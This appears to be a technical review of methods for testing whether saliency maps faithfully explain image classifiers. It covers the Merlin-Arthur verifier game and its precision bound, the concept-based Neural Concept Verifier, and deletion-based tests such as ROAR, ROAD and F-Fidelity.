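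| One fruit or many fish | One fruit each | All six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever possible, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with many fish or many fruits, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7. But each fish has a precision of only 0.5, because it occurs in exactly one picture of each class.

Morgana can do little against this code. All six fish that could mislead Arthur in the second class are in the same picture, and she needs only one of them to win there, so the other five are redundant. In a contest between maskers, redundancy makes it hard to tell good masks from bad ones. Here it keeps Morgana from exposing the code, which is her role in the game.

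Wäldchen and colleagues call this effect asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ. For a class, a set of features *F* and a feature *z* from that set, they compare how concentrated the features are outside and inside the class:

$$\kappa(z, F) = \frac{P(\text{picture contains } z \mid \text{other class, contains something from } F)}{P(\text{picture contains } z \mid \text{this class, contains something from } F)}$$

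Let *F* be the six fish. In the second class, the only picture with fish contains all six, so the numerator is 1 for each fish. In the first class, each fish is in one of six pictures, so the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6. To get κ for a whole dataset, one takes the highest feature ratio in each picture, averages these ratios over the pictures, and finds the class and the set *F* that maximize this average. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6.

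### What the guarantee is worth

Let ε<sub>c</sub> be the completeness error and ε<sub>s</sub> the soundness error, each for the class where it is larger. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 - \varepsilon_c + r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

*B* is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one, and α measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. The table gives the guaranteed precision for α = *B* = 1 when both errors are equal.

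| κ | Errors of 0.05 | Errors of 0.01 | Errors of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 196 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

With balanced classes, a guaranteed precision below 0.5 doesn't rule out selections that carry no information about the class. In the fish and fruit example, both errors are 1/7. Wrongly assuming κ = 1 would give a guaranteed precision of 0.71, well above the true precision of 0.5. The correct κ of 6 gives a guarantee of 0.36.

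The paper proves that κ can't exceed the number of different possible selections from one image. If Merlin may show only one of 196 patches, κ is at most 196. If Merlin may show ten, this limit rises to 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and the guarantee is useless unless the actual κ is far lower.

The other unknown, α, compares how often Morgana finds a misleading selection with how often Merlin finds a helpful one, counting only pictures that contain a selection with which Merlin can succeed. In one constructed example, Merlin shows the only non-black pixels in a picture, which are easy to find. To mislead Arthur in the other class, Morgana would have to search a full picture for a few pixels whose values add up to a given sum, which is computationally hard. Arthur then seems reliable only because Morgana is too weak. An auditor who checked a company's hiring system with a weak Morgana could likewise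 overestimate the system's reliability.

For small tables of data, Morgana can try every subset of features of a given size. A census dataset with 14 features, for example, has only 3,432 subsets of seven. For images, the practical advice is to make Morgana at least as powerful as Merlin.

### Digits and census data

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on handwritten digits, where precision can be estimated because small groups of pixels recur across images. For example, one set of pixels selected from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. The classifier had to distinguish 2 from 4, or 6 from 9. Merlin and Morgana were either neural networks or Frank-Wolfe searches, which optimize the selection of pixels for each image separately.

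The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks and much too low for very small ones. One reason is that, with few pixels, Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes, and the bound depends on the worse class. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a network and Morgana a search algorithm, because Morgana could then optimise directly on the test images.

The researchers assumed κ and α were small constants, and the measured precision never fell below the resulting bound. This suggests Merlin and Arthur didn't exploit a large κ, but it doesn't show that κ was small, because the dataset may contain a fish-and-fruit code that training didn't find.

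Another experiment, with the digits 1 to 5, tested whether Morgana is needed. When Merlin and Arthur trained without Morgana, they learned a code, and Arthur's error rate stayed low even for small masks, although the selected pixels carried less and less information about the digit. With Morgana, the researchers' measure of cheating fell to zero, and Arthur made more mistakes when the masks were small, as one would expect from an honest system with too little information.

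On the census data, the task was to predict a person's sex, which was itself one of the available features. Merlin could show only one feature and received a penalty for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin avoided the penalty by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature was shown. With Morgana and the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45 per cent.

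Ordinary attribution methods gave no such protection. For each of six methods, including DeepLIFT, DeepShap and guided backpropagation, the team trained a separate network to produce misleading attribution scores. The networks still predicted sex with about 98 per cent accuracy, but the scores no longer highlighted the sex feature. A network without that feature reached only 75 per cent, so the manipulated networks must have used it.

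The team had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because both are closely related to sex. When they put these features back, Merlin could avoid showing sex and still get Arthur to 71 per cent accuracy, mostly by showing the relationship. Words like "husband" and "wife" do reveal a person's sex, so Merlin isn't using a code. The game can force Merlin to show informative features, but someone still has to decide which of them a classifier may use.

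### How hard is it to exploit κ?

Since nobody can calculate κ for real photographs, Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, asks whether a dishonest Merlin and Arthur could exploit a large κ. They would have to find uninformative selections that still produce high completeness and soundness. Wäldchen proves that finding such selections is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

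The proof translates a known hard problem, finding the *k* points in a network that have the most lines between them. Each point becomes a picture outside the class, and each line becomes two pictures inside it, together with two features that Merlin could show for them. The honest feature occurs only in those two pictures. The deceptive one also occurs in the two outside pictures for the line's endpoints, so its precision is 0.5. Merlin wants to use as many deceptive features as possible, but Arthur's soundness limits them to *k* outside pictures in total. Merlin's best strategy therefore corresponds to the *k* points with the most lines between them.

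Even approximating the best deception is hard if a further conjecture about random networks holds. No efficient algorithm can then guarantee a deception within a factor of about *m*<sup>1/8</sup> of the best, where *m* is the number of available features. This factor grows slowly and is only 5.6 for a million features, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that always achieves a sixth of the maximum deception at that size.

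The result also concerns only the worst case. Wäldchen points out that classification itself is NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks classify real pictures well. The paper's conclusion that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative" goes beyond what the theorem supports. A better argument for optimism, plausible but not a proof, is that a deceptive strategy would have to be learned from the training pictures and still work on new ones.

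### Playing with concepts instead of pixels

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) applied the game to large photographs by replacing the pixels with concepts. A fixed network, the concept extractor, first turns each picture into a list of scores. For photographs, the extractor is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and each score measures how well the picture matches one of 10,000 common words and two-word phrases. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur names the class from them.

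The table gives completeness for the two games and ordinary accuracy for the other classifiers. COCOLogic is a set of photographs classified by logical rules about the objects they contain.

| Classifier | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel game | 35.06% | 15.27% | 42.57% |
| Concept game | 67.04% | 83.32% | 75.42% |
| Arthur with all 10,000 scores, before the game | 77.07% | 85.96% | 81.39% |
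| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 81.45% | 65.80% |

The concept game's soundness was above 99.9 per cent on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The pixel game's soundness on ImageNet was 99.65 per cent despite its low completeness, probably because Arthur often answered "Don't know".

The results of the two games are not directly comparable. In the pixel game, Arthur was a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, and received 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels on ImageNet and 32 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100. In the concept game, each of the 32 scores summarises the whole picture. Results in the pixel game were much better on simple computer-generated scenes with three classes, where Arthur received about 9 per cent of the pixels and completeness reached 96.6 per cent. The poor results on photographs may therefore be due partly to the small masks and the large number of classes.

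The comparison with ResNet-50 also needs care because much of the concept game's accuracy presumably comes from CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures. The row for all 10,000 scores is a better baseline for judging how the game affects accuracy. Compared with using all the scores, restricting Arthur to 32 and training against Morgana lowered accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet and by less than 3 on CIFAR-100.

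Using concepts instead of pixels makes the game much easier to train. Training took about five hours on ImageNet, compared with three days for the pixel game. The explanations are also much easier for a person to understand than scattered pixels. For "cowboy hat", Merlin's most frequent choices were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots".

Morgana matters as much here as in the smaller experiments. When Turan and colleagues set γ to zero, so that Arthur learned only from Merlin's selections, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 per cent on ImageNet. Every positive value of γ they tried brought soundness back up.

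### What the concept extractor leaves unexplained

The concept game explains how Arthur gets from the scores to the class, but not how CLIP gets from the pixels to the scores. One of Merlin's most frequent choices for the class "crate" was the concept "crate". Arthur may well have relied on that score, but a developer would still want to know whether CLIP responded to the crate or to the warehouse around it. The original question about saliency maps then applies to CLIP instead of the classifier.

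Hiding a concept also doesn't hide any part of the picture. If Morgana withholds the score for "candle", the score for "candles" contains much the same information. A vocabulary of 10,000 phrases has many near-synonyms, so redundancy remains a problem when the inputs are concept scores instead of pixels.

The game can't detect a misleading pattern that holds throughout the training data either. If grey cubes occur in only one class, for example, they have perfect precision, and Morgana can't find them in images of any other class. Turan and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes in which irrelevant details, such as a cube's grey colour, indicated the class during training. On the three-class version, the concept game's accuracy was 99.4 per cent when the misleading details were present and 94.2 per cent when they weren't. A similar classifier without the game did slightly better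 on the second test, at 95.0 per cent, although Turan and colleagues claim in the text that the game did best. Adding 105 training images without the misleading details raised the concept game's accuracy to 97.1 per cent, while the other classifier's barely changed, at 94.8 per cent.

The precision guarantee still depends on κ and α, which Turan and colleagues didn't estimate. They present the theory as motivation for the method, not as a certificate for their results. Calculating κ would require considering every possible set of selections. Knowing κ for the selections Merlin actually makes would be enough, but that requires counting how often each selection occurs in each class, and these counts would already give the precision without the bound. With CLIP, even the counting fails, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same 32 scores.

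Turan and colleagues suggest that κ can't exceed the number of active concepts in a picture, which would be small, but this seems too optimistic. The original theorem counts all the selections a picture contains, and there are more than 10<sup>92</sup> ways to choose 32 scores out of 10,000. The smaller limit would hold if Merlin showed only one concept at a time.

The argument given for α is that Merlin and Morgana have the same architecture. This makes it plausible that Morgana is strong enough, but two networks with the same architecture can still differ in how well they learn their tasks. The measured soundness therefore describes Arthur's resistance to this particular Morgana, and a stronger one might find misleading selections that this one missed.

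### An attribution method in Merlin's seat

These games produce a new classifier whose decisions come with a selection of evidence. They don't explain a network already trained in the usual way or rank attribution methods. But Merlin is only a procedure that takes an image and returns a selection from it. In *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan (2023) points out that a saliency method can do this too, by returning its *k* highest-scoring pixels.

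A ranking contest could work as follows:

1. The organisers train Arthur on complete pictures, on random masks and on masks from a strong Morgana. They then freeze the network. None of the competing methods supplies masks during training, so none can develop a code with Arthur.
2. Arthur classifies a complete picture. Each method explains this answer, even if it is wrong, and its highest-scoring patches become its mask. The methods don't receive the true class, since that would give them information Arthur didn't have.
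3. Arthur receives each mask separately. A method's score is the share of pictures for which Arthur repeats the original answer, compared with the share for random masks of the same size.

A frozen Arthur would also make κ less important. If random masks don't depend on the picture, a visible fish is equally likely to come from either class in the fish-and-fruit dataset. An Arthur trained only on such masks would learn to give a single fish no weight, so a method that showed fish would gain nothing. The code works only if Merlin and Arthur can adapt to each other. Training against Morgana introduces some masks that do depend on the picture, but it should make Arthur less vulnerable to tricks like the bird's head made of background, which Wäldchen and colleagues attribute to a lack of robustness against Morgana.

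The methods could also play Morgana. Each would explain the class that Arthur considers second most likely, and its score would be how often its mask makes Arthur choose that class. Redundancy makes this harder than playing Merlin, so it might separate the methods better, as removing patches did in Covert and colleagues' test. But if Arthur is as sound as the one in the concept game, almost every mask will fail and all the methods will score close to zero, so the organisers would have to compare Arthur's probabilities instead of its final answers.

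A debate would be closer to the direct matches in Connect Four. One method would choose patches to support Arthur's first answer, another would choose patches to support the second, and Arthur would decide after seeing both selections. The methods would then swap sides. If the first answer won both times, each method would have won once and the picture would provide little evidence about which was better, so redundant pictures would produce many ties.

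The main practical difficulty is finding a suitable Arthur. If an Arthur trained on pixels or patches answers "Don't know" to most small masks, as the one in the pixel game on ImageNet may have done, even a good method has little chance to outperform the others. A vision transformer that ignores hidden patches might do better, but the resulting ranking of methods would still apply only to that network, just as the Connect Four ranking applies only to PI-50.

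Parts of such a contest already exist. Jethani and colleagues scored selectors with an evaluator trained on random masks, and Covert and colleagues ranked attribution methods with a surrogate. Neither test had a "Don't know" answer or a Morgana. In 2023, Turan planned to compare the Merlin-Arthur classifier with LIME, SHAP and LRP on medical images, but not to use Arthur to judge those methods. Turan also reported early results on photographs of house numbers, where the classifier's selections mostly covered the digit it had to find. The research project behind the classifier ended in March 2026, according to its web page, IOL's *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. None of the publications on that page includes a ranking of attribution methods.

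## Deletion tests that keep the model on familiar inputs

Until someone runs such a contest on photographs, deletion tests such as pixel-flipping are the closest working substitute. An ordinary classifier hasn't been trained on images with many pixels removed, and later tests try to fix this by changing the network, the values that replace the removed pixels, or the number of pixels removed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

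A deletion test gradually replaces the pixels or patches of a picture with a neutral fill, starting with those the saliency map scores highest, and records the classifier's output for one class after each step. An insertion test starts with only the fill and restores the pixels in the same order. If the output is plotted against the fraction of pixels replaced or restored, the area under the curve is the average output over the test. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. *Less is More* (2025), which presents a newer attribution method, still uses both measures.

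The toy cat classifier, which needs the snout and at least one ear, gives these areas:

| Ranking | Output while deleting | Deletion area | Output while inserting | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snout, left ear, right ear | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| left ear, snout, right ear | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| left ear, right ear, snout | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 |

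In the first row, the output drops from 1 to 0 over the first third of the axis, so the deletion area is that of a triangle, 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.17.

Neither the deletion area nor the insertion area is enough on its own to tell the rankings apart. The second and third rankings get the same deletion area, although the third puts the indispensable snout last. Both begin with an ear, which the classifier can do without, and in both cases the classifier fails at the next removal. Insertion separates the second ranking from the third but not from the first, because the classifier needs both the snout and an ear, and the order in which they are added doesn't matter.

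### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with deleted pixels differ from its training data. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete images fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Only about 13 of the 76 points lost therefore reflect information that a network could not recover from the remaining pixels.

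Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. An attribution method first scores the pixels in every training and test picture, using the original network. The researchers then replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each picture with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy. The further the accuracy falls, the better the method. They repeat this for shares between 10 and 90 per cent.

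They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately ranked those four last, then removed features in ranked order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only uninformative features were being removed, which made the wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

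On photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one) all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. These results were consistent across three datasets. When Hooker and colleagues instead kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, all the methods scored about the same. Covert and colleagues' test on ImageNette showed the same pattern.

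Retraining has the same drawback as a surrogate when images contain redundant features. If the original classifier recognises pandas only by the bamboo, a faithful map marks the bamboo, but once the bamboo is deleted, the retrained network learns to recognise the animal instead. Accuracy hardly drops, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that marked both the bamboo and the panda would score better, although the original network ignores the panda.

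Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a signal is removed. They suggest looking for a sudden drop as the share of removed pixels rises. Such a drop could reveal the redundancy, but it wouldn't improve the faithful map's score. In Catav and colleagues' terms, ROAR is a better test for the scientist, who wants to know where the information is, than for the engineer, who wants to know what one model uses.

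Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR only on the small images in CIFAR-10, because comparing eight methods took 120 training runs, too many to repeat on ImageNet.

### ROAD: hiding the shape of the mask

A retrained network can learn from the holes left by deletion as well as from the remaining pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the class is the side of the picture an object is on. A good map marks the object and the test removes it, but the retrained network learns to predict the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the test gives the map a poor score.

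They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask, *x'* the picture after filling, and *I* the information that one quantity gives about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information the filled picture gives someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the filled picture. If the holes are easy to see, the mask can be recovered from the picture, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

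The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from one method, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on full pictures. The leak may also explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a mask that follows the outline of a bird contains a lot of information about the class and a random mask contains none.

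Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the missing pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the missing pixel gets 80 + 30 = 110. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to make the pattern harder to recognise.

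With this fill, retraining made little difference. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. With a fixed colour, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so the network can't switch from the bamboo to the panda, and the test measures the model that people want explained. But if either one is already enough for that model, its output won't fall until both are removed. The fill also restores some of the evidence. If a map marks scattered pixels, the fill averages their surviving neighbours and comes close to the original values, but it can produce only a smooth blur over a solid area. ROAD should therefore favour coarse maps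 over fine ones, regardless of which are more faithful, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD.

### Fine-tuning one model for every method

Fine-tuning the classifier on masked pictures before the test avoids both problems, provided the masks don't depend on the pictures or on any attribution method. The same network can then be used to test every method, and the holes are familiar to it but reveal nothing about the class. This approach is similar to the surrogate models described earlier, but so far researchers have used much lighter masks with it.

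Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each ImageNet picture into 16 patches. They fine-tune the network with one random patch deleted from half of the pictures, so that pictures with a missing patch are familiar to it. For the test, they delete each patch on its own, record how far the network's score for the correct class falls, and calculate the rank correlation between these 16 drops and the saliency map's total score in each patch. The average over all test pictures is the in-domain single-deletion score, where 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

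Fine-tuning changed the network only slightly. Accuracy on complete pictures rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and the probability of the correct class moved by an average of 0.05, compared with an average difference of 0.13 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The choice of fill also no longer mattered much. The ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking when Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random colours, and 0.96 when they used blur.

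Among methods that work on any network, integrated gradients with a random starting picture instead of a black one scored highest, at 0.255. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, scored 0.236, and the absolute gradient scored 0.127. BagNet, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.797 with its built-in maps. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so the effect of deleting one patch is unusually easy to predict, which may partly explain its high score.

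Deleting one patch at a time, like every occlusion method, misses the importance of patches that can substitute for each other. For the toy cat with an extra whiskers patch that the classifier ignores, deleting the snout gives a drop of 1 and deleting any of the other three patches gives a drop of 0. The Shapley values correctly rank the ears above the whiskers, but the test penalises this, giving them 0.82 instead of 1. A map that scored the ears zero would get a perfect score. Such redundancy is probably common in photographs. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 still classified 54 per cent of the test pictures correctly when Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal did the most harm, so in most of the pictures it could recognise, no single patch was indispensable.

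Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, remove several pixels at once but limit their number. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on pictures with up to 10 per cent of the pixels missing at random. To test a map, they take its *s* highest-ranked pixels, remove half of them at random, up to 10 per cent of the picture, and average the loss of accuracy over 50 draws. On a picture with 1,024 pixels, they would remove 50 of the top 100 but only 102 of the top 512. They compute a second score by removing low-ranked pixels in the same way.

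On CIFAR-100, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 41.8 per cent when a random tenth of the pixels was missing. After fine-tuning, its accuracy with the same proportion missing was 73.0 per cent. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the same method to text and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. Language models may need fine-tuning less. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a simple text classifier lost less than three points without it when a tenth of the words were missing.

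Redundancy is a more serious problem for F-Fidelity than for the other tests. Suppose ten of a picture's 196 patches contain copies of the signal, and a map ranks all ten among its top 20. Removing a random half of those 20 has only a 1 in 184,756 chance of removing every copy. The classifier almost always has a copy left, so this good map scores no better than a random one.

### Testing the tests

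Zheng and colleagues compare evaluation tests rather than attribution methods, using maps whose order of quality they control. They take a map made by an established method and produce six versions with increasing amounts of random noise. A sound test should rank these from cleanest to noisiest. The table shows the correlation between this order and each test's ranking when the test removes high-ranked pixels. A value of 1 means the ranking is correct, and -1 means it is exactly backwards. R-Fidelity removes pixels in much the same way as F-Fidelity but skips the fine-tuning. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

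| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | -0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | -0.99 | 0.83 | -0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | -0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100, scoring noisier maps as better. F-Fidelity did best, but R-Fidelity already ranked the maps perfectly in three of the four cases, which means much of the improvement comes from removing fewer pixels rather than from fine-tuning. All four tests got the order right when they removed low-ranked pixels instead.

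However, a test that detects added noise can still incorrectly rank two clean maps from different methods by faithfulness.

### How far the tests disagree

Hesse and colleagues applied several tests to the same maps. In the table below, higher is better in every column.

| Method | Many patches deleted in order | One patch deleted, ordinary network | One patch deleted, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
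| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| Integrated gradients, random start | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients, black start | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

Integrated gradients with a random start ranks first in the last column but 15th of 19 methods in the first. The rank correlation between these two columns, calculated from the paper's scores, is about 0.37 across all 19 methods. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.89. The choice between deleting one patch and deleting many evidently changed the ranking more than fine-tuning did, although Hesse and colleagues stress the importance of fine-tuning.

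Another of their experiments may explain why. The test normally computes a map once, for the complete picture, and uses it until every pixel has been deleted. When they recomputed the map after each deletion, integrated gradients moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. They suggest that the sign of a score matters more after small changes to the picture, and its size after large ones. Redundancy would also make recomputing the map helpful, because the second ear becomes indispensable once the first is deleted, and only a new map can show this.

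SmoothGrad's performance varied with the test. It did badly in ROAR, as it had in Connect Four, and it lowered the scores of the maps that Hesse and colleagues applied it to. Yet in ROAD, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad beat the other three versions of integrated gradients. The networks and datasets differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but reading only one of the papers would give the wrong general impression. DeepShap and guided backpropagation, which tied for first place in Connect Four, did badly in a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the pixels these two methods ranked highest didn't lower accuracy until 70 per cent of the picture had gone. In the same experiment, smoothing alone brought another method's map level with the best.

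A deletion test can rank methods differently depending on which pixels it removes first. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of -0.01 with a fixed fill colour and retraining, and 0.61 with ROAD's fill. The researchers point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method can be good at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

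The values used to replace deleted pixels affect how much a test hides and what it adds. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that painting each region of a picture in its own average colour hid less from a classifier than painting every region the same colour. The difference grew as the regions became smaller and more uniform. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the output fell during pixel-flipping both because information was lost and because isolated pixels looked unnatural. Inpainting doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that with a simple inpainter, integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. It links this to adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing much evidence. Occlusion and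 LRP didn't have this problem.

### Tests in use in 2026

Recent papers on classifiers often combine several tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of integrated gradients that adds the coarse structure of a picture before its details. The paper proves that the method's path is optimal in a mathematical sense but notes that this doesn't make the maps faithful. It evaluates faithfulness using tests with and without retraining, a test designed to avoid leakage through the mask, and a comparison with the object's location. A method that wins all of these is unlikely to owe its lead to the quirks of one test, though every test that removes pixels can still misjudge redundant evidence.

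Researchers have also applied deletion to other tasks without the repairs. In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, so an explanation concerns a whole region. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) replace the top-ranked 20 per cent of pixels inside the region with an average value and measure how far the network's confidence in the region falls. They do the same outside the region, where a large effect counts against the map. They use ordinary pretrained networks. A method that masks squares of a grid came first in deletion, which is unsurprising because the test works almost the same way. A gradient method with broad maps came first in insertion, and Sakib and colleagues chose not to rank methods by insertion alone.

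Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, need a different measure of output. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, first let the model write a response. They then remove parts of the picture and words of the question, and calculate how probable the model still finds the original response. For a response of *n* words or word pieces *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub> and an altered input *X'*, the score is

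$$f(X') = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X', y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so for two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 it is 0.6. Across six benchmarks, their method VTRACE raised the insertion area by an average of 7.1 per cent and lowered the deletion area by 18.0 per cent when it ranked picture and text together. VTRACE had some advantage, because it sets the balance between picture and text by measuring how much the response's probability falls when either is masked.

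The formula also creates a new kind of redundancy, because the model predicts each word given all the earlier words of the original response. If the response has already mentioned an officer's cap, the model can predict a later reference to it even after the cap is deleted from the picture. On one benchmark, MMStar, VTRACE's deletion area was 0.352 when the test deleted only parts of the picture and 0.180 when it also deleted words from the question. Much of the response evidently remains predictable without the picture.

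### Compared with the game

The tests with fine-tuning keep two important parts of the Connect Four design, because the classifier has learned what a missing patch looks like and the score is objective. A deletion test can measure faithfulness more directly than the tournament if it tracks the network's original answer. A map can then get full credit for explaining a mistake, whereas a Connect Four team may gain from hiding the reasons for a bad move. ROAR and F-Fidelity lose this advantage because they count correct answers.

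A deletion test scores each saliency map separately, so no method benefits from what another omits. In Connect Four, a player can exploit a threat that the other team's masker has failed to reveal. However, deletion tests give every method the same pictures, whereas in the tournament each team's moves affect the positions it must later explain.

Image classification also lacks sequences of decisions, which make small differences between masks easier to detect. If one mask causes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of moves and another on 2 per cent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 moves is 18 per cent for the first and 33 per cent for the second. A classifier decides only once per picture, so the gap stays at one percentage point. But a test set like ImageNet's has 50,000 pictures, enough to detect that gap easily.

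A greater limitation is that these tests delete few pixels. Hesse and colleagues delete one sixteenth of the picture and Zheng and colleagues at most a tenth, while the tournament hides half of the colours and a contest on photographs would have to hide far more. Zheng and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned on heavier masks could stay above 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with half of the pixels missing. But the network agreed less often with the original one as the masks used in fine-tuning got heavier, so a test that hides enough pixels to overcome redundancy may end up testing a different model.

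## Benchmarks in which the important features are known

A deletion test infers which features matter from how a network's output changes when the image is altered. Alternatively, researchers can build the data or the network so that the important features are known in advance, like the winning line of pieces in Connect Four, and then check whether the saliency map marks them.

Redundancy also complicates these benchmarks, because a network may not use a planted feature that predicts the label if something else in the picture predicts it too. Suppose a researcher adds a small stamp to every X-ray that shows a tumour, trains a network on these pictures and finds that the saliency maps don't highlight the stamp. The maps may be wrong, or the network may have learned to recognise the tumours without using the stamp.

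### Reassigning the labels

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) solves this by making the rest of the picture uninformative. For example, we could start with 1,000 photographs of common terns and 1,000 of a very similar species, Forster's tern. We keep each label with probability *r* and swap it otherwise. If *r* is 0.5, each label applies to about 500 birds of each species, so the bird no longer predicts the label. We then add a watermark to every picture whose new label is "common tern". A network that uses only the bird will be right half the time, while one that uses the watermark can always be right. If the trained network gets 95 per cent of 200 test pictures right, it must be using the watermark, because guessing would do that well only about once in 10<sup>44</sup> attempts.

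For other values of *r*, a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. The score for a saliency map is the share of its total attribution that lies in the altered region *F*:

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

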